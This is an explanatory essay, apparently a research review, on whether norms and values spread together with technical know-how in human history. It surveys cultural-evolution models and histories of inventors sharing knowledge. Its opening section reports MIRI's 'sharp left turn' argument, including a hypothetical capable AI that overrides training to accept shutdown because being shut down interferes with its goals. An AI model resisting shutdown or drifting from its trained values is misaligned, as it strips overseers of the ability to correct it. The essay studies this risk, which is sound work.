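# Did norms and values spread together with know-how in human history?

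## The question and where it comes from

Human culture is what people learn from one another rather than inherit through their genes. It includes techniques and rules of conduct, and a learner often picks up both from the same people. For example, the older hunters in a band of hunter-gatherers show a young man how long to make an arrow, and he also learns from them that whoever brings down an animal shares the meat.

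The philosopher Aron Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, uses arrow length and food sharing as examples of cultural evolution, the process in which socially learned habits vary, pass from person to person, and spread or die out depending on how well they work. The two habits spread for different reasons. A hunter with good arrows gets more game, and other hunters notice and copy him. Food sharing becomes more common because bands that share hold together better and more of their members survive. A boy may learn both habits in one afternoon, but because separate pressures sustain them, they need not improve at the same rate.

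For most of human history, the question of whether norms and values spread together with know-how would hardly have come up, because techniques barely changed. The earliest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, and Vallinder notes that until the past few hundred thousand years, innovations took at least a hundred thousand years to become established. The pace picked up about 12,000 years ago with farming, when people also began to cooperate in larger and more hierarchical groups. People have since gone from bows to nuclear weapons, but it is disputed whether their norms and values have changed to a comparable degree.

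### Some terms

A *capability* is what a person, society or AI system can do, such as kill an antelope from a distance, and includes its techniques, tools and weapons. A *norm* is a shared rule of conduct that people expect each other to follow, and they disapprove of or punish those who break it. Meat sharing is a norm if the band shames a man who hides his kill. A *value* is what a person or group considers good or worth pursuing, whether or not a rule enforces it. A hunter who would share his meat even if nobody could find out whether he did values generosity. Another hunter may share only because he fears gossip, and so follow the norm without holding the value. An observer who counts shared antelopes cannot tell the two men apart.

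An *institution* is a lasting set of connected norms. A court, for example, combines rules about who may accuse, who judges, and what everyone must do after the judge decides.

*Cumulative culture* is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Vallinder illustrates this with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In 1860 a small party of European explorers ran out of provisions in the interior of Australia, and local Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant themselves and copied the steps they could see, pounding the seeds and baking bread, but they grew steadily weaker on it and some of them died. Nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic without an elaborate preparation, which Aboriginal people had developed by trial and error over many generations.

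The same thing could happen with norms. Someone can acquire a weapon from another society without the customs that governed its use there, just as the explorers got the bread without the procedure that made it safe.

### The sharp left turn

The dispute matters in AI safety because two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that an AI system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. Alignment means the match between what the system pursues and what its makers intended it to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Nate Soares gave a fuller account in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he spoke of a "sharp left turn".

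Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI system that works well far outside the conditions of its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need to practise its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that as the system's abilities extend to new conditions, its good behaviour will prove shallow and fail to carry over.

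The central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Our ancestors evolved to feel hunger and enjoy sex rather than to want fitness itself, and in the conditions of the time these drives led to much the same behaviour. Their descendants eventually became clever enough to understand fitness and plan for it, but they did not adopt it as a goal. They continued to enjoy food and sex, and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Human abilities had grown enormously, but human behaviour no longer tracked fitness.

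Yudkowsky explains why abilities would carry over to new situations when goals don't. A creature with a false belief makes wrong predictions and finds out, but it gets no such signal when its goal fit the training target in every situation it met and departs from that target elsewhere. Soares compares competence to a well that a learner slides into, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so almost any training pushes in that direction. He sees no similar slope towards the goals the trainers had in mind, which leaves open what the competence gets used for.

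Soares adds that growing competence can undo earlier training. Developers might train a system, in a range of games, to let certain characters remove it from play, and the training might hold up well in every test. But a far more capable system would recognise that being shut down interferes with nearly any goal it could have, and Soares thinks this recognition would override the trained habit.

This evidence is thin, and both men acknowledge it. Yudkowsky calls human evolution "our one data point", though he thinks that is a reason to take it more seriously. Soares says he is summarising his position, not arguing for it. Yudkowsky says farming arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff and did not immediately break the link with fitness. The link broke later, during a fast burst of technology that included contraception. One change MIRI lists from that burst is that cultural evolution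 had begun to shape people's minds far more than before.

Culture is therefore already part of this account, as one of the things that pulled people away from fitness. It also appears in an objection Soares reports hearing, that perhaps humans overtook the other animals simply because they invented culture, and nothing that grows up inside an existing culture could overtake them. Soares doesn't develop the objection, but others have. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributed the whole human leap to the passing of learning between generations. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews that reply and several others.

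If culture carried human capability forward, we can ask about culture what Soares and Yudkowsky asked about genes. When capability leapt forward, did the norms and values that people had deliberately taught each other spread with it? This case differs from the one about genes because nobody taught children to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, and no band held that as a norm. Adults did teach children to share, keep promises and respect certain marriages, alongside toolmaking and hunting, and the children's brains were much like the adults'.

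If norms and values did spread together with know-how, optimists would have a historical case to weigh against the example of condoms, which people use even though evolution selected for reproduction. This would not refute the sharp left turn, because people might keep their grandparents' values while ignoring genetic fitness, and an AI system is not a child of the same species as its trainers. If norms and values did not spread with know-how, human values would have diverged twice, once from genetic fitness and once from the values of earlier generations.

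### Three readings of "kept pace"

People who say that norms kept pace with know-how can mean at least three things. *Joint transmission* is the claim that people learn norms and skills through the same channels at the same time, as the young hunter does. *Sufficiency* is the claim that norms were strong enough to restrain how people used new powers. *Fidelity* is the claim that people kept their values as their capabilities grew.

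The history of British slavery shows how far know-how and norms can diverge. English ships first carried captives across the Atlantic in the 1560s. British merchants and planters used ocean-going ships, firearms and sugar mills, which were new or newly combined, to build an economy on enslaved labour. Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

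Someone interested in sufficiency may count this as a success, because a norm stopped ships that could still have made the voyage. But the traffic had by then gone on for more than two centuries, so anyone who wants norms to restrain a power *before* it does its damage should probably count it as a failure.

The slaveholders, at least, did not pass on their values intact, because their belief that one person could rightfully own another did not last.

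The history of plantation slavery fits the claim that norms and skills are passed on together. A planter's son learned how to run a sugar estate along with the rules about owning the people who worked on it, and both were passed down for generations. Those rules were the norm that abolitionists had to overthrow. Evidence that people learn norms and skills together therefore doesn't show whether the norms are good or whether they restrain anyone.

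Whether values were passed on faithfully also depends on whose values one picks and how broadly one describes them. Many abolitionists were devout Christians who appealed to the old command to love one's neighbour. That broad value survived and people applied it to more neighbours, while narrower beliefs about who may own whom changed radically. Anyone who claims that values persisted, or failed to, should therefore specify how broadly they are describing them.

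It is sometimes good that values are not passed on faithfully. Vallinder observes that we find at least some of the values of almost any earlier era defective, if not horrifying, and that later generations will probably think the same about some of ours. Much of what people call moral progress consists of abandoning older values. This makes things harder for the developer of an AI system, who wants the values she has trained into it to persist as it becomes much more capable. If the system later revised them as thoroughly as the abolitionists revised the planters' values, she could not easily tell whether the change was an improvement or a disaster.

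### Two expectations

On one view, as weapons became deadlier, people also developed laws, constitutions, courts, democratic government and eventually treaties against the spread of nuclear arms. Research on cultural evolution offers a mechanism for part of this. Vallinder explains that groups whose norms support larger-scale cooperation tend to outcompete groups whose norms don't, and that a tribe that can keep its clans from favouring their own at everyone else's expense has an advantage over one that can't. Greater power and better rules could then reinforce each other.

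Competition between groups can take the form of violent conflict, which rewards order inside the group but not obviously restraint towards outsiders. A tribe with bad norms can also lose to a tribe with better ones, but humanity as a whole has no rival to lose to. Competition between groups therefore gives no direct reason to expect good norms at the global level, where the largest dangers now lie.

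The opposite view is that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) dates the present danger from the first atomic test in July 1945, when humanity began to acquire the means to destroy itself. He argues that the foresight and institutions needed to handle such means have grown only haltingly. For example, he notes that the body supporting the international ban on biological weapons had a smaller yearly budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. In Ord's considered judgement, the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is about one in six. He attributes most of this risk to human technology.

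In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu trace the gap to moral psychology. For most of their existence, humans lived in small groups with tools that could hurt only people nearby, and their moral dispositions are still suited to those conditions. People care much more about family and friends than about strangers or the distant future. They also feel more responsible for harm they do with their own hands than for harm they allow or cause jointly with millions of others. Persson and Savulescu add that harming is easier than helping. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people in a minute, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many. Technology multiplies both powers, but the power to harm was greater to begin with. They doubt that moral education will close the gap in time, and they recommend research into biomedical ways to improve people's moral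 dispositions.

Both camps are mainly talking about sufficiency, but they partly talk past each other because they look for norms in different places. Persson and Savulescu look at what individuals are disposed to care about, which may have changed little since the Stone Age. The optimists look at courts and treaties, which have changed a lot and can make people behave better even if their characters haven't improved. But a treaty can lapse quickly, and then people's characters matter again. Ord's complaint is harder for the optimists to avoid because it concerns the institutions themselves.

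Different kinds of evidence bear on different readings of the dispute. Mathematical models, histories of inventors who shared their knowledge, and experiments with children and adults bear mostly on joint transmission, since they deal with how norms and skills pass from one person to another. Comparisons across societies show which combinations of norms and skills occur. The main evidence on fidelity comes from statistical studies of values over centuries and of what happened to values when a new technology arrived. Evidence on sufficiency has to come from cases where people had a power and might have used it: the attempts to ban gas and aerial bombing, the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, and the long-run counts of violence. Evidence that moral concern has widened to include more people, and some animals, can support sufficiency, because wider concern may restrain the powerful, but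 it counts against fidelity, because it departs from what earlier generations valued. Experiments on AI systems test most directly whether trained values survive a gain in capability, though so far only in systems much less capable than the one Soares had in mind.

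## Mathematical models of how skills and norms spread

A young hunter could learn from any of the older men in his band, and what the next generation knows and believes depends on whom he and his friends choose. Researchers in cultural evolution assume a rule for choosing teachers, apply it to everyone in an imaginary population, and calculate how common a habit becomes after many rounds of learning. The calculation shows what would happen if people learned by that rule. Experiments and fieldwork are needed to test whether they do, and modellers often use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

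In the equations below, p is the share of people who have a habit, and p′ is the share after one more round of learning.

### Copying success and copying the majority

*Payoff-biased transmission* means copying the behaviour that visibly yields the best results. Suppose a few hunters use a longer arrow that brings home more game. The simplest equation for its spread is

p′ = p + s·p(1 − p)

where s measures how strongly the arrow's advantage sways learners. The product p(1 − p) appears because a hunter can switch only after meeting someone who does things differently, and such meetings are rare when almost everybody or almost nobody has the new arrow. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, derive the same expression for the expected change and note that copying success plays the role that natural selection plays in genetics.

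If one hunter in twenty has the arrow and s is 0.2, then sp(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.0095, so the share rises from 0.05 to 0.0595 in one round. The growth then speeds up, and after sixteen rounds more than half the hunters have the arrow, provided that those who have it let others look at it.

*Conformist transmission* means copying the most common behaviour more often than its share alone would produce. Vallinder gives the example of a shopper who finds that three out of five websites recommend the same headphones. She is a conformist if her chance of buying that pair is more than 60%. The simplest equation is

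p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of conformity. The new factor, 2p − 1, is the share of people who have the habit minus the share who lack it. It is negative whenever fewer than half have the habit, so minorities shrink and majorities grow.

Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, derive this factor by treating conformity as if it were success-copying in a game where the best choice is to do what most others do, such as keeping to one side of a narrow path. If keeping left has a payoff of D·p and keeping right has a payoff of D·(1 − p), the difference is D(2p − 1). Substituting this difference for s in the payoff equation gives the conformity equation.

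Suppose that one hunter in twenty follows a norm of giving meat to widows outside his own family, and that D is also 0.2. The change is 0.2 × 0.0475 × (−0.9), or about −0.0086, so the share falls from 0.05 to about 0.041. After sixteen rounds, when most hunters have the new arrow, fewer than two in a thousand still follow the norm.

This result holds for good and bad norms alike. If 95% of a village believe in killing accused witches, the same equation raises their share to almost 96%. Conformity preserves whatever the majority already does and blocks anything new. That helps people copy norms faithfully, but it would have protected the planters' belief that they could own people just as well as it protects generosity. Under pure conformity, the early abolitionists' view would have died out because they were a small minority.

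Conformity can hold back new techniques too. If learners respond both to success and to numbers, we can add the two effects:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

With both strengths at 0.2, the long arrow still spreads from its 5%, but it gains only a tenth as much in the first round as before. If s were below 0.18, it would disappear. A new practice therefore needs a visible advantage to spread despite conformity, and techniques are more likely to have one than norms are. A hunter can see within days that an arrow flies better. A hunter who shares meat gives up food immediately, while the benefits go mostly to other people and may not come until the hungry season.

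For a costly norm like this, copying success works against the norm. If it does so with a strength of 0.1, while conformity keeps its strength of 0.2, the norm grows only when 0.2(2p − 1) is greater than 0.1, which means more than 75% of people must already follow it. This example fits Molleman and colleagues' finding about social dilemmas, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person does better by not cooperating. They find that with enough conformity, cooperation can survive where it is already common but cannot spread when it is rare.

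The equations give the difference in speed in rounds, which have no fixed length in years. Sixteen rounds take sixteen years if hunters compare arrows once a year, but about four centuries if each generation learns once, in childhood.

### Copying the whole hunter

Learners often can't tell which skill, or which part of it, made someone successful, but they can see whom other people watch and defer to, and copy that person. This is called *prestige-biased transmission*, and the copying often extends to matters unrelated to what earned the respect. Egozi and Ram cite research in Fijian villages, where people who know a man as a great fisherman may also copy how he grows yams.

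A boy who copies a good hunter's arrows may in the same way copy his views on sharing, revenge or marriage. A simple equation for the effect on a norm is

p′ = p + w(q − p)

where w is the share of learners who copy the prestigious hunters in everything, q is the share of those hunters who hold the norm, and the remaining learners copy people at random. Suppose that 5% of the band but half of its best hunters believe in giving meat to widows. If a fifth of the boys copy the best hunters, the norm rises from 5% to 14% in one round. It spreads faster than the arrow did on its own merits, although it did nothing for anyone's hunting. If the best hunters happen to be bullies, bullying spreads in the same way.

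In the models, prestige is the strongest reason to expect norms and skills to spread together. But the norm in the example becomes more common only because the admired hunters happened to hold it more often than other people did (q > p).

Without such a link, copying prestigious people does not favour any particular trait. In Egozi and Ram's model, learners choose a teacher one after another, weighing how successful each person looks against his prestige, meaning how many learners have already chosen him. If they considered only prestige, each possible teacher would have one follower on average, whatever his habits, but a few people who attracted early followers would end up with most of the learners. Prestige therefore makes cultural change faster but more random, and it weakens selection for useful techniques. If one person among 1,000 invents a technique with an advantage of s = 0.005,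 Egozi and Ram's formula gives it about a 1% chance of eventually taking over when learners consider only success, and about 0.16% when they give prestige nine-tenths of the weight. A technique with no advantage would have a 0.1% chance.

Skills and values stop spreading together when learners can test them separately. Egozi and Ram use the example of grips in table tennis. A spectator may copy the winner's grip along with everything else the winner does, or she may try several grips and keep the best. Similarly, a boy can test an arrow by shooting it at a tree, but he can't test a belief about revenge that way. If he can learn to make the arrow without spending years around its maker, he may never pick up the maker's belief.

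Followers may also imitate a leader without adopting his values. *The Big Man Mechanism* presents a set of models of how leaders spread cooperation. In these models, if each follower has an 80% chance of copying a cooperative leader, there is about a 64% chance that any two followers in a large group both copied him. Cooperators therefore deal mostly with other cooperators and can benefit from cooperating. But this depends heavily on followers keeping the behaviour and later passing it on. If they cooperate only out of fear or deference, cooperation spreads under a much narrower range of conditions.

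Norms and know-how can also spread separately when learners care strongly about results. Battu and Srinivasan (2020), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games*, simulated 100 people who could donate to a common pot or keep their money. Donating cost money but earned prestige, and people who gave nothing lost prestige. Between generations, each person compared himself with a randomly chosen other and might copy how readily that person gave. Donations stayed high when learners cared only moderately about money and at least as much about prestige. When they cared strongly about money, cooperation disappeared, even if they cared equally about prestige. Prestige supported cooperation because Battu and Srinivasan awarded it for generosity, and the same copying would spread conquest in a society that admires conquest.

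Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, point out that one group may scorn or be indifferent to a person whom another group treats as a role model. An outsider could then adopt that person's tools without adopting their morals.

### Punishment can stabilise almost any norm

Punishment can sustain a norm even when following it is a burden. Suppose a hunter loses an amount c by sharing a kill, and an amount F, in fines, beatings or lost friends, by hiding it. He does better to share whenever F is greater than c, regardless of how much his meat benefits others. The same penalty would make him accept a loss of c to follow any other norm, such as cutting himself at funerals, even if nobody gained from it.

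The best-known version of this result is Boyd and Richerson's (1992) *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, which shows that punishment can stabilize other behavior as well as cooperation. Punishment explains how a norm lasts once people enforce it, but not why they enforce that norm rather than another. It could sustain a rule against poisoning arrows meant for human enemies, or a rule requiring every man to poison them. Knowing that a society strictly enforces its norms is therefore little help in judging whether those norms restrain dangerous powers.

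Punishing is also risky, since the offender may hit back. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the resulting problem. A villager who shares his meat but never confronts those who don't gets the benefit of an orderly village while others do the punishing. If learners copy successful people, they will copy him until too few punishers remain. One answer is conformity, which can keep punishment common once it is common. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) offer another in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. Punishers do much worse than their neighbours only while many people break the rule. Once nearly everyone obeys, punishers have almost nobody to punish and do about as well as everyone else.

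Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated how cooperation and the inclination to follow norms evolved together over 30,000 generations in 500 groups of 16. Each simulated person weighed material gain, following a moral rule and doing what others did, and could inherit a stronger or weaker inclination toward each. They varied the value of cooperating and of punishing those who didn't cooperate under the moral rule. Cooperation evolved most readily when punishing had a much higher value than cooperating. When cooperating had the maximum value and punishing had half that, only about 3% of people ended up cooperating, probably because free riders exploited those who had internalized the rule.

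In the groups where punishment worked, people split into two types: some had strongly internalised the rule and enforced it even when this left them worse off materially, while the others cared only about material gain and cooperated to avoid punishment. Almost everybody followed the norm, but only the enforcers held the value behind it. If the others had gained some new power that let them escape punishment, they would have had no reason to keep cooperating.

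### Competition between groups

If punishment and conformity can stabilise almost any norm, neighbouring bands may settle on very different ones, some of them harmful. Researchers have proposed that the better norms prevail through the competition between groups described earlier, which they call *cultural group selection*. The term also covers one group imitating another.

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that this process works much better on culture than on genes. They cite fighting among clans in the New Guinea highlands, which fairly often destroyed a clan as a social unit. Most of the losers survived and found refuge with other clans, and their genes made the groups more alike genetically. But if newcomers adopt their hosts' customs, either out of conformity or because they would otherwise be punished, the losing clan's norms disappear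 even though its members live on.

The New Guinea records contain little about the winners' norms. Richerson and colleagues therefore also describe the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of the southern Sudan, whom the anthropologist Raymond Kelly had studied. Nuer norms spread because they produced larger fighting forces, not because they restrained the use of force. Nuer customs about the cattle that a groom's family pays for a bride led them to maintain larger tribes than the Dinka, so they could field more men in a dispute. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka and absorbed many of them.

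Selection by the destruction of groups is also slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated from the New Guinea extinctions that a single beneficial norm would need some 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

Norms can spread faster if people imitate successful neighbours. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, extended a standard model of imitation to a population divided into groups. They found that beneficial norms can spread rapidly under plausible conditions, even if no group is destroyed. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, explains a version of the model using norms about drinking, which harms people in the long run. Members of one group copy people in a more successful group, and the norm then spreads within their own group.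 Collins asks whether this is really group selection, since a norm that spreads inside a group would seem to need to benefit the individuals who adopt it.

The conformity equation suggests how this could happen. Suppose that in each round a fraction m of those who lack a norm adopt it from an admired neighboring group. This adds m(1 − p) to the right-hand side of the equation, and the norm will then grow from any starting point if m is greater than D/8. If D is 0.2, for example, more than 2.5% of those without the norm must adopt it in this way each round. At lower rates, a norm that starts out rare remains a small minority. At higher rates, it eventually passes the halfway mark, after which conformity speeds its spread instead of slowing it.

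People who imitate another group can copy only some of its traits, such as its weapons but not its laws. Boyd and Richerson found that norms from different groups can recombine, so a village might take its rules on sharing from one neighbour and its rules on oaths from another. This should speed up improvement, but it also separates traits that used to occur together. Santana and colleagues (2016) observe that less successful groups typically adopt only some of the traits of successful ones, and that group selection may not explain which ones they choose.

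### Where the models disagree

Molleman and colleagues conclude that conformity hinders the spread of cooperation. Many researchers have held that it helps, because it makes people within a group alike and keeps groups different from one another. Molleman and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into groups of various sizes and started with a single cooperator. Cooperation was more likely to take over when learners relied more on conformity, but those learners also relied less on payoffs, which worked against cooperation. To separate the two effects, they ran a comparison in which people copied someone at random instead of the majority. Cooperation spread more easily under random copying in every case they tried, because a cooperator who arrives in a selfish group faces pressure from conformity as well as from payoffs.

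This seems to contradict Boyd and Richerson's finding about rapid imitation, but the two models make different assumptions about contact. Molleman and colleagues assume that people copy outsiders so rarely that each imported habit has either died out or taken over before the next arrives, which means m is close to zero in the equation above. They also cite a simulation in which conformity did promote cooperation when whole groups replaced other groups, but cooperation could not evolve when it had to spread between groups one person at a time.

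Kido and Takezawa's results fall between these positions. When their simulated people began with almost no tendency to conform, conformity did not evolve, and cooperation depended entirely on the moral rule and the punishers. They then tested people who were already moderately conformist for other reasons, such as the usefulness of local habits in finding food. Under one moral rule, this raised cooperation from 3% to more than 70%. Conformity usually kept some groups cooperative long enough for punishers to establish themselves, and then it faded. Cooperation averaged 86% in simulations that ended with punishment as its main support, against 39% where conformity remained the main support. These results also depended on having each generation begin with random behaviour. When children copied their parents instead, conformity kept groups selfish.

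Other critics doubt that people conform as blindly as the theory requires. A hunter who notices that he would eat better by breaking the norm may break it. *Why humans might help strangers* reviews models in which nonconforming learners do better than conforming ones, and others in which conformity undermines helping.

Group selection may also depend on the cooperation it is meant to explain. A clan that goes to war together already has members who risk their lives for one another when each would be safer at home. Competition can spread cooperation from groups that have it, but the first such group must have got it some other way. Similarly, Kido and Takezawa fixed the moral rule in their simulation from outside, allowed it to favour only cooperation and punishment, and let groups with more cooperators leave more descendants. Their model shows how people might come to obey such a rule, but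 does not explain where the rule came from.

Defenders can reply that the process started small. In Molleman and colleagues' model, the first cooperative group arises by chance, most easily when groups are small. Richerson and colleagues imagine that early humans were only slightly more cooperative than other primates. In their account, simple institutions favoured people who could live by rules, and these people could then sustain more demanding institutions. The argument is coherent but hard to check, because the archaeological record permits only weak inferences about how early humans organised themselves.

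Mathematical models can yield testable predictions, but more mathematics won't settle how often real bands copied their neighbours or how strongly people conform. If group selection shaped norms of cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with groups whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, interviewed 759 people from nine clans of herders in Kenya and found this pattern. It fits the theory, but people might also favour those who resemble them because they find them easier to understand and trust.

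## Models and histories of knowledge sharing among inventors

The longer arrow described in the last section spread because its owners let other hunters look at it, but they had reasons not to. A hunter who spends a winter testing different lengths loses food, while a neighbour who copies the finished arrow in an afternoon gets the same advantage with much less effort. If learners imitate whoever does best, they will imitate the neighbour, and eventually nobody will experiment. The inventor can hide his arrow, but then nobody else can improve it, and the design may be lost when he dies.

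Know-how therefore seems to depend on at least one norm, that inventors share what they find. This would give people who think norms kept pace with know-how a stronger argument than the example of the boy who learns about arrows and manners from the same hunter, because without the norm there would be much less know-how for him to learn.

### A model of sharing and hoarding

Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues, in *From information free-riding to information sharing*, model this dilemma with three kinds of people. Open innovators bear a cost c to invent something with a benefit b, share it with everyone, and receive a reward x, such as fame or gratitude. Closed innovators also bear c, plus a cost d to hide the invention. Hiding works with probability p_h. If it fails, everyone gets the invention and the inventor receives x. Non-innovators only copy what is public.

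All three benefit equally from public inventions, so that benefit cancels out when we compare them. The remaining payoffs are:

- open innovators: x − c
- closed innovators: p_h·b + (1 − p_h)·x − c − d
- non-innovators: 0

Open innovators do better than non-innovators when x > c. The benefit b does not appear, because an invention that doubles everybody's harvest gives its inventor no lead over the neighbours who copied it. To compare open with closed innovators, we cancel c from both payoffs and move the terms in x to one side, which leaves

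d > p_h(b − x).

Sharing beats hoarding when it costs more to hide an invention than the inventor can expect to gain by hiding it.

Suppose c is 0.1, x is 0.2, d is 0.05 and hiding always works (p_h = 1). If b is 0.2, an open innovator gains 0.1, a closed one gains 0.05 and a copier gains nothing, so sharing spreads. If b rises to 0.3, the open innovator still gains 0.1, but the closed one now gains 0.15. The closed innovator gains more than the open one whenever b is above 0.25.

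Accumulating knowledge tends to raise the benefit of an invention. A steel axe is worth more than a stone one, but nobody could have made it without a long public history of axes and metalworking. When Mesoudi and colleagues let this benefit, b, grow with the stock of public knowledge, hoarders won from the same starting values that had favoured sharers. A norm of openness can thus increase capability to the point where inventors do better by breaking the norm.

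This result depends on x staying fixed while b grows. If bigger discoveries bring their inventors more fame, the gap between b and x need not widen. The result also depends on how well people can keep secrets. The general threshold is b = x + d/p_h, so sharing survives until b reaches 0.3 if hiding works half the time, and until 0.7 if it works one time in ten. Printing, postal services and cheap transport all made secrets harder to keep, and they were also products of accumulated know-how. Growing know-how can therefore either weaken or protect the norm of sharing, and we can't infer from the model's illustrative numbers which effect was larger in any given century.

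### Where the reward for sharing comes from

In the later versions of the model, Mesoudi and colleagues replace x with specific reasons why sharing might pay.

One is kinship. If inventors teach only their own children, the habit of inventing and sharing takes over even when x is zero, because a child inherits the habit together with the inventions. This is a very pure case of joint transmission. In a variant where children learned skills from both parents but took their habits from only one, some children got an inventor's knowledge without the burden of the inventor's habits, and free-riders survived alongside the sharers.

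Teaching within the family also slows the accumulation of knowledge. Populations in which everyone could learn from everyone accumulated orders of magnitude more knowledge and were much less vulnerable to copying errors. Mesoudi and colleagues mention the expert adze-makers of West Papua, who teach only their sons or nephews, through apprenticeships of five years or more. Such long training may reduce errors when a boy has a single teacher.

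Reputation can extend sharing beyond the family. In a simulation of 200 people, each person looked at some candidates and taught the one with the best reputation for sharing. Sharing took over almost every time when people could choose from the whole population and knew everyone's reputation, but not when they considered only one random candidate. It was less successful when people knew only the reputations of those who had taught them personally. Giving the original inventor extra credit also helped sharing spread, which may explain why scientists fight so bitterly over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did.

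Sharing can also spread through cultural group selection. Mesoudi and colleagues simulated 20 groups of 50 people, one of which began with inventors who shared knowledge only among themselves and punished members who didn't. When two groups clashed, the one with more knowledge won, and its habits and knowledge replaced the loser's. Sharing spread if clashes were frequent and punishment was heavy enough, but migration between groups undermined it. Medieval Venice restricted such migration by law, forbidding expert glassmakers to leave the city and take their skills to rival states. In the model, as among the Nuer, a norm spread because it helped the group that held it defeat others.

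Whether reputation motivates real people is less clear. In online experiments, 716 participants from Britain and China could pay to innovate and then choose whether to share the result. The first version of the preprint, *Cumulative cultural evolution is facilitated by relatively indiscriminate information sharing*, concluded that people shared widely but that choosing partners by reputation was too weak to explain it. The revised version, *Experimental evidence that reputation-based partner choice facilitates information sharing in humans*, concluded that the evidence tentatively supports a role for reputation. The versions differ most on what happened once reputations could no longer affect who received knowledge. The first reports that sharing persisted, while the revision reports that people's preference for sharing fell to about the level of their preference for not sharing. It would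 be unwise to rely much on either version until someone repeats the experiments.

### Inventors who shared with their rivals

The economic historian Joel Mokyr credits much of the growth of knowledge in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to the Republic of Letters, a network of thinkers, including Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton, who openly exchanged ideas, data and methods. In his account, ruling families and governments competed to protect and reward these thinkers, because a famous scholar brought his patron prestige. Mesoudi and colleagues think their reputation model supports Mokyr, since letters and printed books spread reputations as well as discoveries. The model does fit his account, but only loosely, because it does not include patrons.

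Industry offers better-documented cases. Robert Allen named the practice in *Collective invention* (1983), his study of ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north of England, between 1850 and 1875. These firms spent little on research but freely told their competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked, according to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001). Each new furnace could improve a little on the last. Through many small steps, the firms made their furnaces taller and the air blast hotter, which cut fuel use.

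Nuvolari's own case study covers the steam engines that pumped water out of the copper and tin mines of Cornwall. Coal had to come by sea from Wales, so mine owners cared greatly about an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. James Watt's engine eventually reached a duty of 26 million, compared with about 10 million for the best engines of the older type. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged the mines a third of the money they saved on fuel. They also used Watt's broad patent to block other engineers' improvements, and won in court in 1799.

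The patent expired in 1800, but the engines improved little for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design, operation and duty of each engine. Around the same time Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and left others free to copy it. An engineer wrote in 1844 that the average duty had risen from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million, and that the best engines exceeded 100 million. He found it hard to say who had made each improvement.

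Trevithick's design was itself a large advance, and a boom in copper gave the mines reason to build new engines, so the journal can't explain all of the progress. But the decade of stagnation suggests that ending the monopoly was not enough, and that engineers made faster progress once they could compare results.

Cornish openness was also a norm, with a penalty for breaking it. Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, report that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from about 9% before 1813 to under 1% in the following four decades, while its engineers led the world. James Sims patented a new engine in 1841 that ranked second best in the *Reporter*, but other engineers and mine owners disliked the patent and preferred not to adopt the design.

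### Why the sharing often stopped

The Cornish had selfish reasons to be open. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the whole district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good figure in the *Reporter* helped an engineer attract work. The system did not require many inventors to go beyond self-interest, but some did. Humphry Davy, who was also Cornish, refused to patent his safety lamp for miners in 1815 because he wanted it to spread quickly.

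Bessen and Nuvolari explain why even direct competitors may lose nothing by sharing knowledge. Suppose it costs ten cents to weave a yard of cloth by hand and six cents by power loom. While there are too few power looms to supply everyone, buyers still need the hand weavers, so the price stays at about ten cents. A mill owner who teaches a rival to weave for five cents can still sell his own cloth for ten. Once power looms have replaced the hand weavers, competition among the mills sets the price, and a rival taught the same method could undercut him.

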